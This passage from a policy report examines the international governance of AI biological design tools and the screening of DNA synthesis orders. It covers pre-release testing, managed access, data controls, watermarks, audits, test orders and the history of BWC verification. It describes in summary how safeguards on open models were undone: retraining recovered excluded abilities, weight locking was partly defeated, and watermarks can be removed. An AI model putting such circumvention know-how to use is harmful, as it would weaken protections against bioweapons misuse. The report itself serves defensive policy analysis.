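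Lewis seems right that nobody could now write a number into a treaty and expect it to last ten years. His criticism of agreements that rely on a procedure is less convincing. Governments might still be reluctant to join one, because they would be promising to accept a technical committee's future decisions without knowing which of their own laboratories those decisions would affect. But Lewis's preferred alternative, amending existing non-proliferation agreements, faces the same difficulty, because the Australia Group would also have to describe design tools in order to add them to its control list.

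### Testing tools before release

Once the agreement defines which tools it covers, it can set duties for their developers. Testing before release is the natural first duty, since the results would determine what else a developer has to do. Chan and colleagues recommend testing a model for a set of dangerous abilities, then testing it again after trying to overcome its safeguards by retraining it.

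Few university laboratories could do this alone, because they lack the staff and many have no one cleared to handle the test material. RAND is developing a calculator that would roughly estimate a model's risk from characteristics that developers enter, and this could serve as the short assessment. National institutes could then test the few tools that appeared to pose a serious risk. BABL AI's *AI Report Warns Falling Barriers Could Put Bioterrorism Within Reach* summarizes a proposal for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead such evaluations with support from AI safety institutes in other countries. Small countries could accept those results, much as they could accept another country's verification of screening software. The tests should be run only on computers, because making a hazardous design to see whether it works would create the danger that the test is meant to prevent.

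Some developers will not want to hand an unreleased model to a foreign government. Chan and colleagues describe how a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that a particular model took a particular test and got the stated result, without revealing the model's weights. The method still takes a great deal of computation for large models, and it can't prove that a model has no dangerous abilities beyond those the test covers.

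Testing an open-weight model before release can still stop the release, but it can't cover every change that users make later. A regulator who tests only the developer's version learns little about what the model will be able to do a year after thousands of people have downloaded it. The second round of testing, after deliberate retraining, is therefore more important for any model that will have open weights.

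### Managed access

A developer whose tool fails its test can still offer it through managed access. Large companies can run such a service themselves. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes giving trusted researchers access to the company's latest systems to speed up the design of vaccines and other countermeasures.

A university group has no department for vetting users, and its members would probably rather spend their time on research. In 2024 NTI proposed a shared managed-access platform that would also offer scientists additional resources, which is a sensible incentive. A small laboratory might agree to keep its model weights private in return for free computing and user checks, and the governments in an agreement could share the cost.

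Users would need to prove that they are legitimate, and they could use the same evidence that DNA suppliers accept from customers. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes also requiring biosafety certification for access to models with high-risk biological capabilities, on the grounds that AI will bring more inexperienced people into laboratory work and so cause more accidents. But many countries have no body that issues such certificates. The agreement would have to accept equivalent evidence, or scientists in those countries would lose access to the best tools.

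Chan and colleagues consider access control the most important safeguard because the others depend on it. A developer who hosts a model can watch for suspicious use, check the designs it produces and cut off a user. None of this is possible once the weights are public, so a government can't restrict access afterwards.

Managed access also achieves more when the model is hard to copy. Epoch estimates that a training run of 10^24 operations costs in the high millions of dollars, so most private groups could not afford to imitate Evo 2. Restricting a model that is cheap to rebuild, such as RoseTTAFold, would delay imitators much less. AI agents that help people build their own tools will probably make imitation even cheaper.

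### Controls on the most sensitive data

If data limits progress more than compute, governments might achieve more by controlling the data. Chan and colleagues describe a proposal for "Biosecurity Data Levels", which would apply stricter controls to a dataset the more it could help someone misuse AI. Laboratories already use a similar system of biosafety levels for handling live microbes. Database managers and research funders could do much of the work, since they already decide where scientists deposit data and on what terms.

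Evo 2's developers tried a voluntary version of this by leaving viruses that infect people out of the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised the choice in a commentary published with the phage study. But in a passage that Kovac quotes, they warned that retraining the model on pathogen data could partly undo the exclusion, and said it was still unclear how easily this could be done.

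Chan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained Evo 2 on data from human viruses and gave it a modest ability at one prediction task. Other researchers got the open version of ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins that its developers had removed from the training data. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares have worked on weight locking, which makes an open model harder to retrain. They report that attackers who knew about the lock still recovered some of the missing abilities, and they recommend it only as an extra layer of protection.

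Data controls remain more effective than managed access after a tool is openly released, but only if the withheld data stay hard to get. Most known pathogen genomes have been public for years, and no agreement will change that. An agreement could more realistically cover new data, especially future experimental measurements of what makes a pathogen more harmful, which laboratories could share through a secure system from the start.

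Even these controls have drawbacks, because scientists in many countries need to see new sequences within hours during an outbreak. A country that sends out its samples will also be unhappy if only a few wealthy institutions may train models on the resulting data. The controls should exempt ordinary outbreak surveillance and apply the same conditions of access to scientists from every party.

### Watermarks and origin records

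A design tool could also mark its output so that a DNA supplier can tell where a sequence came from. On 30 September, Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026) announced a family of such watermarks from Google DeepMind in *SynthID Bio*. An algorithm marks a protein sequence by adjusting some of the tool's choices of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, to form a pattern that only someone with the right key can detect.

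Watermarking a protein is difficult because small changes can easily spoil it, as *FoldMark* (2024), a paper on an earlier watermark, explains. DeepMind tested SynthID Bio on binders, proteins designed to stick to a chosen target. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*, reports that marked binders performed as well as unmarked ones against three targets in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues mention two other sequence watermarks, DNAMark and CentralMark, which researchers have tested only on computers. SynthID Bio is clearly ahead of them, although three targets are a small sample and binders are only one kind of protein.

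NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes how a supplier might use the watermark. When an order arrives, the supplier uses a key to check whether the watermark is present and matches what the customer has said about the design. If the watermark belongs to a tool with good safeguards, the sequence is more likely to be safe. NTI says a watermark doesn't prevent misuse by itself and should be used alongside ordinary screening.

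A supplier can learn very little from a missing watermark, because natural genes don't carry one and neither do designs from most other tools. Someone with bad intentions would use a tool that doesn't add one. Watermarks are mainly useful for helping suppliers clear legitimate orders that resemble nothing in their databases, which would leave reviewers more time for the rest. An agreement should not let suppliers treat unmarked designs as suspicious, at least until marking is so common and cheap that a small laboratory has no reason to go without it.

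Watermarks only partly survive open release. The watermark for protein sequences depends on an algorithm that steers the tool as it generates a protein, so someone running a private copy could probably switch it off. For predicted three-dimensional structures, DeepMind builds the watermark into the weights of AlphaFold 3, so it appears no matter who runs the model. This is sturdier, but Chan and colleagues warn that users can weaken or remove such marks by altering the model. DNA suppliers also receive sequences, not structures, so the structure watermark is more useful to managers of scientific databases than to DNA suppliers.

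An agreement could help to settle who should hold the keys. If hundreds of suppliers each held a key from every developer, one would eventually leak, and anyone who had it might be able to forge a trusted tool's mark. A shared checking service, run similarly to SecureDNA, would let suppliers verify a mark without holding the key.

An origin record is a simpler alternative to a watermark. It is a separate file sent with the design, identifying the tool that produced the sequence and its purpose. NTI proposed attaching such records in 2024 and is now developing a standard for them with Lattice Automation, a software company. A record can hold far more information than a watermark, but anyone can delete it or decline to make one. Records would mostly help honest customers explain their orders, including those who use models with open weights.

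### Export licenses

Governments could also require developers to get a license before sending a design tool abroad, using offices and penalties that already exist. The biggest obstacle is that the Australia Group's rules exempt published material, and American regulations contain a similar exemption. Moulange and colleagues found in 2023 that Commerce Department rules exempted software posted publicly on the internet, and that it was unclear how much a related exemption for "fundamental research" covered.

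The American exemption, however, did not cover certain encryption software or software for producing firearms, even when someone had posted it online. A government could therefore also exclude a narrow class of biological design tools without inventing a new legal principle. Researchers would object that requiring a license to publish is censorship, and courts in some countries might agree.

Licensing would also disrupt ordinary collaboration. Of the 865 models for which Epoch knew the organizations involved, 29% came from teams in more than one country. A doctoral student in Toronto might need a license to receive a file from a co-author in Boston. Parties to an agreement could exempt transfers among themselves, which would spare most of these teams from licensing and give other countries a reason to join.

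An export license could cover both transfers of the weights and online use from abroad for tools that stay under the developer's control. It cannot control tools that are openly released, because anyone can download a file from a public website without a license. For those tools, a license requirement would have to apply before publication, which would make it nearly the same as a rule that a tool must pass a test before release.

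### Whether to control the tools at all

*Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation*, a position paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, makes the strongest call to control the tools. It argues that screening relies on static lists of known pathogens, which AI-designed sequences can evade, and that existing safeguards are aimed at terrorists and would do little against a capable hostile state. It therefore proposes that governments shift their main defense from controlling biological products to controlling the most powerful design tools. An international registry would classify models by risk, and only vetted users could use the most capable ones. The paper also proposes an "International Bioscience Response Reserve" so that all countries could benefit in a health emergency.

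The paper is right that screening against a list of known pathogens will not catch everything AI can design. But screening need not rely on a fixed list, as the software updates tested in the Microsoft-led study showed. The paper's argument about hostile states is less convincing. A government that wanted its own version of Evo 2 could afford to train one and would not need anyone's permission to use it. Access controls would be most effective against individuals and small groups, as would DNA screening.

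Others would leave the tools alone and regulate only synthesis. There are roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, whereas more than a thousand new biological models appeared in the period that Epoch surveyed, many from university groups that could release a model before a regulator knew about it. A supplier can apply the same check to a sequence whether it came from an open model, a secret one or a textbook. Inglesby and Hanke called for legally required screening after the phage study, according to Xinhua, although Kovac reports that they also want new oversight of the technology itself.

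A synthesis-only agreement would be cheaper to run and easier to negotiate, but it would depend entirely on screeners recognizing what a sequence does. If design tools begin to produce harmful sequences that no screener can interpret, governments may have no warning, because the agreement would not have required anyone to provide it.

Many researchers would object to upstream controls even if they worked. Moulange and colleagues, who support several restrictions, call free access to code, data and methods the engine of modern science. The open release of ESM-2, for example, led to much further work. Openness also helps safety research. Outsiders could find the weakness in Evo 2's data filter because they had the weights and could test it, whereas users of a closed model would have had to rely on the developer's claims. It is also unclear, as Chan and colleagues note, how much an open model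 adds to what a determined person could do with published sequences and existing software.

However, open release is the only decision here that nobody can reverse. If a developer keeps a model private for a year and this turns out to have been too cautious, the developer can still publish it, and other people's research will have been delayed by a year. This is a good reason to treat a small number of tools differently, but a poor reason to restrict the whole field, because that would delay research just as much when there is mostly no danger to prevent.

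If negotiators include design tools, they should keep the clause narrow. Developers of tools in the categories closest to pathogens would complete the short assessment before release, and a national institute would have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to ask for a full test. If it didn't reply, the developer could publish. A tool that showed a dangerous ability would be limited to managed access for a year, after which the institute would have to justify any extension. All other tools could be released with open weights, as they are now. The clause would not apply to models that people have already downloaded, including most of the tools rated Red in the risk index. For those, the best place to intervene is still the DNA order.

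## Checking that countries and suppliers comply

Rules on screening, reporting and design tools would be worth little if governments could not tell whether other countries were following them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have disagreed about verification for more than thirty years, partly because they use the word for everything from checking that a company screens its orders, which is fairly easy, to checking that a country has no secret weapons program, which may be impossible.

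### What an agreement on synthesis could verify

An auditor can read a supplier's records and place test orders, which is usually enough to find out whether the supplier screens. To judge whether a government enforces its screening law, other countries would need to know how many suppliers it has licensed, how often it inspects them and what it did about the ones that failed. Evidence of a secret weapons program is much harder to get, because the government is hiding the program. Outsiders mostly learn about such programs from spies, defectors, or inspectors who can enter places the government would rather keep closed.

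The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made civilian medicines. Western governments grasped the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Checks on DNA suppliers would not have exposed the program, and a government running a similar one today could avoid them by giving a military laboratory its own synthesizers or telling a domestic supplier to skip the checks.

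An agreement on synthesis could therefore produce good evidence about whether suppliers comply and moderately good evidence about whether countries enforce the rules, but very little about secret weapons programs. Negotiators should say so openly, because if they present the agreement as a way to expose weapons programs, critics will call it a failure even if it stops every private buyer it was meant to stop.

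### Accreditation and audits

Governments could check DNA suppliers much as they check medical laboratories. A national accreditation body confirms that an auditing firm is competent. The firm then examines the supplier against a published standard, issues a certificate, typically valid for three years, and returns each year for a shorter visit. Accreditation bodies in most large trading countries already recognize one another's work, so a certificate issued in Seoul could be accepted in Paris without a new international inspectorate. The screening software would need its own check, such as the verification NIST is due to provide in the United States.

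A certificate mainly shows that a company had the right procedures when the auditor visited. To find out whether staff follow them all year, the auditor should compare how many orders the company invoiced, sent for screening and shipped. If it shipped 10,000 orders and the screening service logged only 9,200, the company should explain the other 800. The log should come directly from the screening service, because a dishonest company could edit its own copy. The comparison doesn't reveal what customers ordered, so even secretive companies should be able to accept it.

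The auditor also has to read some order files and should draw them from the flagged orders, because few orders are flagged and a random sample of all orders would miss most of them. SecureDNA denied 0.41% of the genes in its developers' trial, so 500 similar orders picked at random would include about two denials. For each flagged order, the auditor should check who reviewed it, what evidence the customer gave and how long the decision took. A reviewer who cleared forty orders in an hour did not examine them properly. The auditor can also run old orders through current software to see whether the company shipped anything that it should now report.

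Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and spot-checked their work. The auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. An agreement on DNA synthesis could copy all three measures cheaply.

The industry's own association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), runs on members' dues and goodwill, as ChinaTalk points out, and has no real power to audit compliance or penalize evasion. Governments would have to supply that power, though IGSC members' experience would be useful in writing the audit standard.

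### Test orders

A tester has to send a supplier a suspicious order to see how it responds, because the supplier's records show only what it wrote down. The order must contain something that should raise an alarm but would harm nobody if the supplier shipped it. This could be a meaningless sequence that the managers of the hazard list have added as a dummy entry, or a fragment of a listed gene that has no effect by itself.

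A dummy entry is the safer choice, and it tests the supplier's whole routine, from the software to the reviewer to the shipping desk. But because it matches the list exactly, it is a very easy test of whether the software can recognize a hazard. Testing bodies can examine that ability separately on computers, without ordering DNA. The tester can cancel most orders once the supplier has approved them, but should let a few run to delivery because some suppliers make a last check before shipping.

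Test orders need legal authority because the tester will usually give a false name and purpose. Suppliers could consent to unannounced tests as a condition of their license, and a few police officials would need to know about each test so that nobody opens a real investigation. In 2023, MIT researchers ran such a test with the FBI's approval. They ordered disguised fragments of a historical pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. No law required the suppliers to refuse the fragments, and the disguise made the orders harder to catch than ordinary ones. Even so, the result is a strong reason to verify what companies say about their screening.

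The number of test orders depends on how small a fault the tester wants to find. Suppose a supplier misses a share *p* of test orders, meaning that it approves them without noticing anything wrong. The chance that it catches any one order is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it catches all of *n* orders is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the tester needs to bring that second figure down to 5%, which gives:

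*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a supplier that misses 5% of test orders, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the tester needs 59 orders. The table also shows that a small test reveals little.

| Share of test orders the supplier misses | Orders needed for a 95% chance of seeing a miss | Chance that only ten orders reveal a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 65% |
| 5% | 59 | 40% |
| 1% | 299 | 10% |

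The number of orders needed is roughly three divided by the miss rate, so a standard five times stricter needs about five times as many orders. Testing the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA with 59 orders each would take about 11,800 orders. If each order cost $200 including staff time, the total would be about $2.4 million, which a group of governments could easily afford. With 299 orders per supplier, it would be about $12 million.

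The formula holds only if each order is an independent trial with the same chance of a miss, which is often not true of real screening. If the software fails to recognize one kind of sequence, it will probably miss every order of that kind, so sending the same sequence 59 times is closer to one test than to 59. The tester should spread the orders over different hazards and kinds of customer, but each group will then contain few orders. With ten orders in a group and no misses, the tester can rule out only a miss rate above about 26%.

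The formula also assumes that the supplier cannot recognize a test. A large company would hardly notice 59 extra orders in a year, but one that fills only 1,000 orders a year would, especially if the extra orders all came from new customers and raised alarms. For small suppliers, testers could spread the orders over several years and rely more on audits of records in the meantime.

Passing the test means that a supplier with the stated miss rate would probably have failed, not that there is a 95% chance that this supplier is good. The result applies only to the kinds of hazard tested and the period of the test. It provides no evidence about purchases split between companies, sellers that never registered, or a favored customer whose orders the supplier has agreed not to check.

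Regulators should not treat one missed test order as proof of negligence. A fairly careful supplier that misses 1% of test orders has a 45% chance of missing at least one in a test of 59. After a first miss, the supplier should find and correct the cause, then be tested again. A second miss of the same kind would be a much better reason to suspend its license.

### Comparing countries

Countries need a way to report their suppliers' results to each other. ChinaTalk compares two measures, the share of suppliers that have passed an outside check and the share of orders that suppliers screen. It describes the share of orders as probably more accurate but harder to collect, because companies dislike disclosing order data. The share of suppliers is easier to report, but many tiny companies can distort it.

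A government that could choose between reporting the share of suppliers it has verified and the share of orders those suppliers fill would choose whichever was higher. Imagine a country with 100 suppliers, five of which fill 90% of all orders. If the government verifies only those five, it has covered 5% of suppliers and 90% of orders. If it verifies only the other 95, it has covered 95% of suppliers and 10% of orders.

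Both figures also depend on which orders and suppliers are counted. Laboratories buy far more short strands than genes, so a country that counted every order could report a high percentage even if its gene suppliers did badly. The parties should count only orders above the minimum length for screening and report gene-length orders separately. They also need a reliable total, because a supplier missing from the national register is left out of both calculations. Business registers, customs data and the IBBIS map of suppliers would help other countries find missing suppliers.

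Neither percentage measures the danger very well. A person refused by nine suppliers can still buy from a tenth that doesn't check, so a dangerous order may still be filled in a country that screens 99% of its orders. Each government should therefore report both percentages, along with how many suppliers still sell without verification and how many failed a test in the past year. Its response to those failures would be the best evidence that it enforces its law.

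The BWC's experience suggests that many governments would report on themselves poorly. Since 1987, members have exchanged annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories and biodefense research. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, found that low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, and a lack of analysis had limited the reports' value. Many of the reports are also closed to the public. An agreement on synthesis should use a much shorter form and pay staff to read the responses.

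Other governments could check the figures by placing test orders across borders. Canadian and Indian authorities, for example, might test each other's suppliers under rules that both had accepted. Countries would be more likely to agree if the results went first to the supplier's own government, with a deadline for correcting any faults before the other parties were told. Governments could also review one another's systems, as they already do with controls against money laundering.

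### Which AI tools can governments check?

Inspectors can check a hosted design tool much as they check a DNA supplier, because every request passes through the host's computers. They can audit the developer's user checks, read its logs and send test requests that should be refused. The formula for test orders also applies to these test requests, as does the warning about sending one kind repeatedly.

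A national institute can also check a developer's published safety tests by repeating them on the same model and comparing the scores. It then has to confirm that the tested model is the one the public uses, because a developer could submit a cautious version and release another. This is simple for a model with open weights, because the institute can publish a digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file) and anyone can check whether the file on the download page gives the same code. For a hosted model, the institute would need continuing access to the developer's system.

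Large training runs are visible because they need a lot of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips by how close they are to working. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, since they show which chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also distinguish AI training from other computing by its pattern of activity, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But that figure comes from settings where nobody was trying to hide the training, and a customer can divide a job among several cloud companies.

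Power use is a cruder sign of AI training. BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, according to Ansari. That is roughly what 120 American homes use, so the training could go unnoticed in an ordinary office park. Power readings also can't distinguish AI training from climate modeling, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

Many biological models need little computing power to train, which makes this worse. One modern AI chip can do perhaps 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, training Evo 2 would occupy 2,000 chips for about four months, which would be hard for a cloud company to overlook. Training RoseTTAFold would occupy one chip for about six weeks, and inspectors could not realistically find a run that small. Many of the tools that an agreement might cover are closer to RoseTTAFold than to Evo 2 in the computing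 power they need.

Several proposals would have the chips count operations or produce proof of what they were used to train. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Even then, they would mainly help with large training runs.

None of these methods can establish that a country or laboratory has no copy of a model's weights, because the weights are a file and copying them leaves the original unchanged. Of the 57 advanced tools in the risk index, 47 had at least one open-source component, calculated from the percentage that Chan and colleagues report. An agreement can require a developer not to publish a certain file, and the other parties can check whether the developer obeyed. It should not include a promise that nobody will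 possess the file, because the other parties could not tell whether anyone had broken it.

### The BWC verification talks, 1991 to 2001

The BWC's drafters left out inspections, and a country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can do little except ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. In 1991, soon after the Gulf War raised fears about Iraqi biological weapons, the parties set up a group of government experts to find out whether verification was technically possible. The group, nicknamed VEREX, examined 21 measures in 1992 and 1993, from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting sites and taking samples. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some of them, particularly in combination, could make it easier to see whether countries were complying.

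In 1994, a special conference created a second group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages in spring 2001. It would have required countries to declare their biodefense programs, their highest-security laboratories and certain other sites. A new international organization would have made random visits to declared sites, asked for clarification when a declaration looked wrong, and investigated suspected violations.

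On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that redrafting would not fix it. He argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect, since a government could keep its weapons work away from declared sites or disguise it as legitimate research. He said visits would put American biodefense secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, which several developing countries wanted to loosen.

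The protocol's supporters, who included most of the United States' European allies, replied that it was meant to make cheating riskier and harder, not to prove that a country was innocent. Declarations would create a baseline, and a government that lied in one would have to keep the lie consistent through later visits and questions. The supporters also pointed out that the text protected commercial secrets by letting the host decide how much visitors saw during a routine visit, and that American chemical companies already accepted stricter inspections under another treaty. Some complained that American negotiators had asked for several of the limits that made the text weak.

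Mahley's objection about detection was largely correct. Inspectors in Iraq after 1991 had much greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, and Iraq still denied having an offensive biological program until 1995. But foreign sales records helped inspectors discredit Iraq's account. They showed that Iraq had bought tens of tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Records of DNA orders might occasionally help expose a false denial too, though a careful government would avoid leaving them.

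The objection that visits could expose secrets was a weaker reason to abandon the whole idea, because negotiators can limit what visitors see, but it had some basis. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefense projects, including one that had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do it. The government called the work defensive, but an international visitor might reasonably have asked how to verify that.

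None of the other countries tried to complete the protocol without the United States. At the review conference that December, the American delegation demanded an end to the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. Governments still resist an inspectorate because they fear exposing commercial secrets, according to Prior (2026) in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

A screening agreement would raise fewer of these difficulties than the protocol did. Auditors would visit commercial DNA suppliers rather than biodefense laboratories, and would mostly examine order records. Drug companies would still worry about keeping their sequences confidential, so the privacy methods described earlier would matter to negotiators as well as engineers.

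### Chemical and nuclear inspections

The American chemical companies in that argument were subject to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the verification system that the BWC lacks. Its members declare any weapons they hold and any industrial plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction of every declared stockpile, a total of more than 70,000 metric tons, which was completed in July 2023. In a normal year, they also make more than 200 routine visits to industrial sites to confirm that the declarations are correct and the plants are not making weapons.

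If one OPCW member suspects another of hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection at any place in that country, declared or not. The executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and the suspected country has no right to refuse. It must give inspectors some access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The country may cover equipment, lock computers or limit which rooms inspectors enter, but if it does, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern another way.

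No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that asked for one and found nothing would look foolish, might reveal its intelligence sources and could expect a request in return. Inspections of declared sites can also miss undeclared weapons. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, less than six months before the Novichok attack in Salisbury. Britain held Russia responsible for the attack, but Russia denies involvement.

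Nuclear safeguards focus on material. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track their uranium and plutonium. Inspectors compare operators' records with their own measurements, and put cameras and seals on stored material. The agency treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and it plans inspections to detect a loss of that size in time to act. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret uranium program partly at a site they had been visiting for years. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the agency more information and wider access at short notice. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work.

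Biology has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. A few cells can grow into a large culture within days, so missing material means very little, and a laboratory can sterilize its equipment long before 108 hours have passed. Traces are also ambiguous because anthrax bacteria, unlike plutonium, are common in nature, and the BWC lets laboratories keep them for peaceful work. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that a growing number of specialists think true verification may be impossible because peaceful and hostile work overlap in this way.

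DNA suppliers are a much better match for these older systems than weapons laboratories. They are commercial companies with addresses and invoices, and there are few of them. Visiting each of the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA once a year would take about as many inspections as the OPCW already makes in industry. Routine visits, the supplier's right to cover anything irrelevant to the inspection, and a legal duty to submit accurate declarations would all carry over well. The IAEA's practice of comparing one set of records with another would too, although inspectors would count screened orders rather than grams of DNA.

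Seals also carry over, since they make it hard for a government to open a container unnoticed, even though they don't prevent it. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI chips, that tampering be hard to hide, because nobody can make hardware that a determined state could never break into. This standard would also suit the locks on benchtop synthesizers and the logs of screening services, because their owners have plenty of time to tamper with them too.

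Challenge inspections are the least promising part to copy, because frequent routine visits that don't imply wrongdoing have worked much better. An agreement could include challenge inspections for a supplier that repeatedly failed tests, but its members shouldn't expect to use them often.

### The American AI proposal

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This came as a surprise because American governments had avoided the subject for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel, and NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

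The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a writer who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the United States submitted no working paper to the BWC meetings that December. The United States did hold a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke alongside officials from three other departments.

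DiNanno suggested AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and improve the screening of DNA orders. He also said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention it when he returned to verification at the end of his speech. The Trench reports that the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would prepare an AI system for the job or keep people's confidence in it.

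These jobs are useful, but most are not verification. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to. AI could help them collect and compare the information they already exchange, including the confidence-building reports that hardly anyone analyzes.

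Fluegel is more hopeful about the politics. He agrees that AI won't solve verification by itself, but argues that diplomats focused too much on the technical details and too little on the political opening. In his view, they could have offered the administration a project it liked, such as supplying American AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and treaty reporting. By December 2025, he already thought they were losing that chance.

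Even an excellent AI monitoring system would need human inspectors to check the laboratories it flagged. Suppose it monitored 10,000 laboratories, five of which were secretly working on weapons. If it flagged 99% of the guilty laboratories and 1% of the innocent ones, it would probably find all five, but it would also flag about 100 innocent laboratories. Inspectors would then have to visit the flagged laboratories, and governments have disagreed about such visits since the 1990s. The 99% figure is also optimistic, because there are very few known weapons programs to train a system on, and the governments that ran them deliberately left misleading records.

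Screening DNA orders is an easier use for AI, because suppliers have many real orders and testers can measure how many hazards the software catches. Screening was on DiNanno's list, so negotiators of a synthesis agreement have a reason to present their project as part of the president's initiative. AI could also help auditors look for reviewers who approve everything, or for similar orders placed from several accounts.

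American diplomats have since taken a narrower view of verification than the speech implied. In February 2026 the United States proposed that a planned group on compliance and verification should focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require countries to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in August the United States also questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures, though delegates agreed on almost all the other text about what the group would discuss.

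The disagreement about articles matters for DNA synthesis because the legal case for screening depends mainly on the duty of prevention in Article IV and the transfer ban in Article III. If BWC verification covers only Articles I and II, it won't include checks on whether governments make their suppliers screen, and a synthesis agreement would need its own audits and test orders.

Trump returned to the General Assembly in September 2026 and repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax. The Straits Times' summary of the speech's major issues, *Trump at UN* (2026), covers AI but does not mention biological weapons.

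## Giving countries and suppliers reasons to comply

Audits and test orders can show who falls short, but they don't give anyone a reason to improve. A supplier that skips screening saves money, and if someone misuses the DNA it sells, the harm falls on people worldwide. IFP points out that without good records, investigators would struggle even to trace the DNA to the company that made it. Governments also have a reason to do nothing, since their countries still benefit when others screen. An agreement therefore needs penalties for countries and suppliers that refuse to comply, and help for those that can't afford to.

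### Why one unscreened supplier matters so much

A buyer who wants to avoid screening needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. If 160 of 200 suppliers screen every order perfectly and the other 40 don't screen, a buyer unaware of screening who picks a supplier at random has a 20% chance of getting the order through. A buyer who knows that some suppliers don't screen can keep trying, and one who can find out in advance which ones they are will succeed every time.

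| Suppliers that screen | One order placed at random | Up to five suppliers tried | Up to ten suppliers tried | Buyer who can identify the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 of 200 (80%) | 20% | 68% | 90% | 100% |
| 190 of 200 (95%) | 5% | 23% | 41% | 100% |
| 198 of 200 (99%) | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) also distinguishes between naive attackers, who order from a random company in its simulations, and strategic ones, who look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, first in the EU and then abroad. RAND estimates that mandatory screening across the EU would stop 35% of attacks, with a plausible range of 23% to 49%. Most of the remaining attacks would succeed through foreign suppliers. Making screening a condition of EU research funding would stop only 6%, and voluntary guidance 1%. These figures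 depend on simplified assumptions about how attackers behave, but they make a good case for an international agreement because the largest remaining gap is foreign suppliers, which the EU doesn't control.

IFP thinks the weakest-supplier argument is overstated, because screening can also deter malicious buyers and help police find them. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Auto theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one.

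The possibility of arrest does change the numbers. Suppose a share *u* of suppliers don't screen, and each refusal has a chance *q* of leading the police to the buyer. A buyer who keeps trying at random until a supplier ships the order or the police arrive will obtain the DNA with this probability:

*u* / (*u* + *q*(1 − *u*))

If one refusal in ten leads to an arrest, the buyer succeeds 71% of the time when 80% of suppliers screen, 34% when 95% do and 9% when 99% do. Reporting refused orders therefore adds more protection as coverage rises. IFP's model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, shows a similar pattern. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%.

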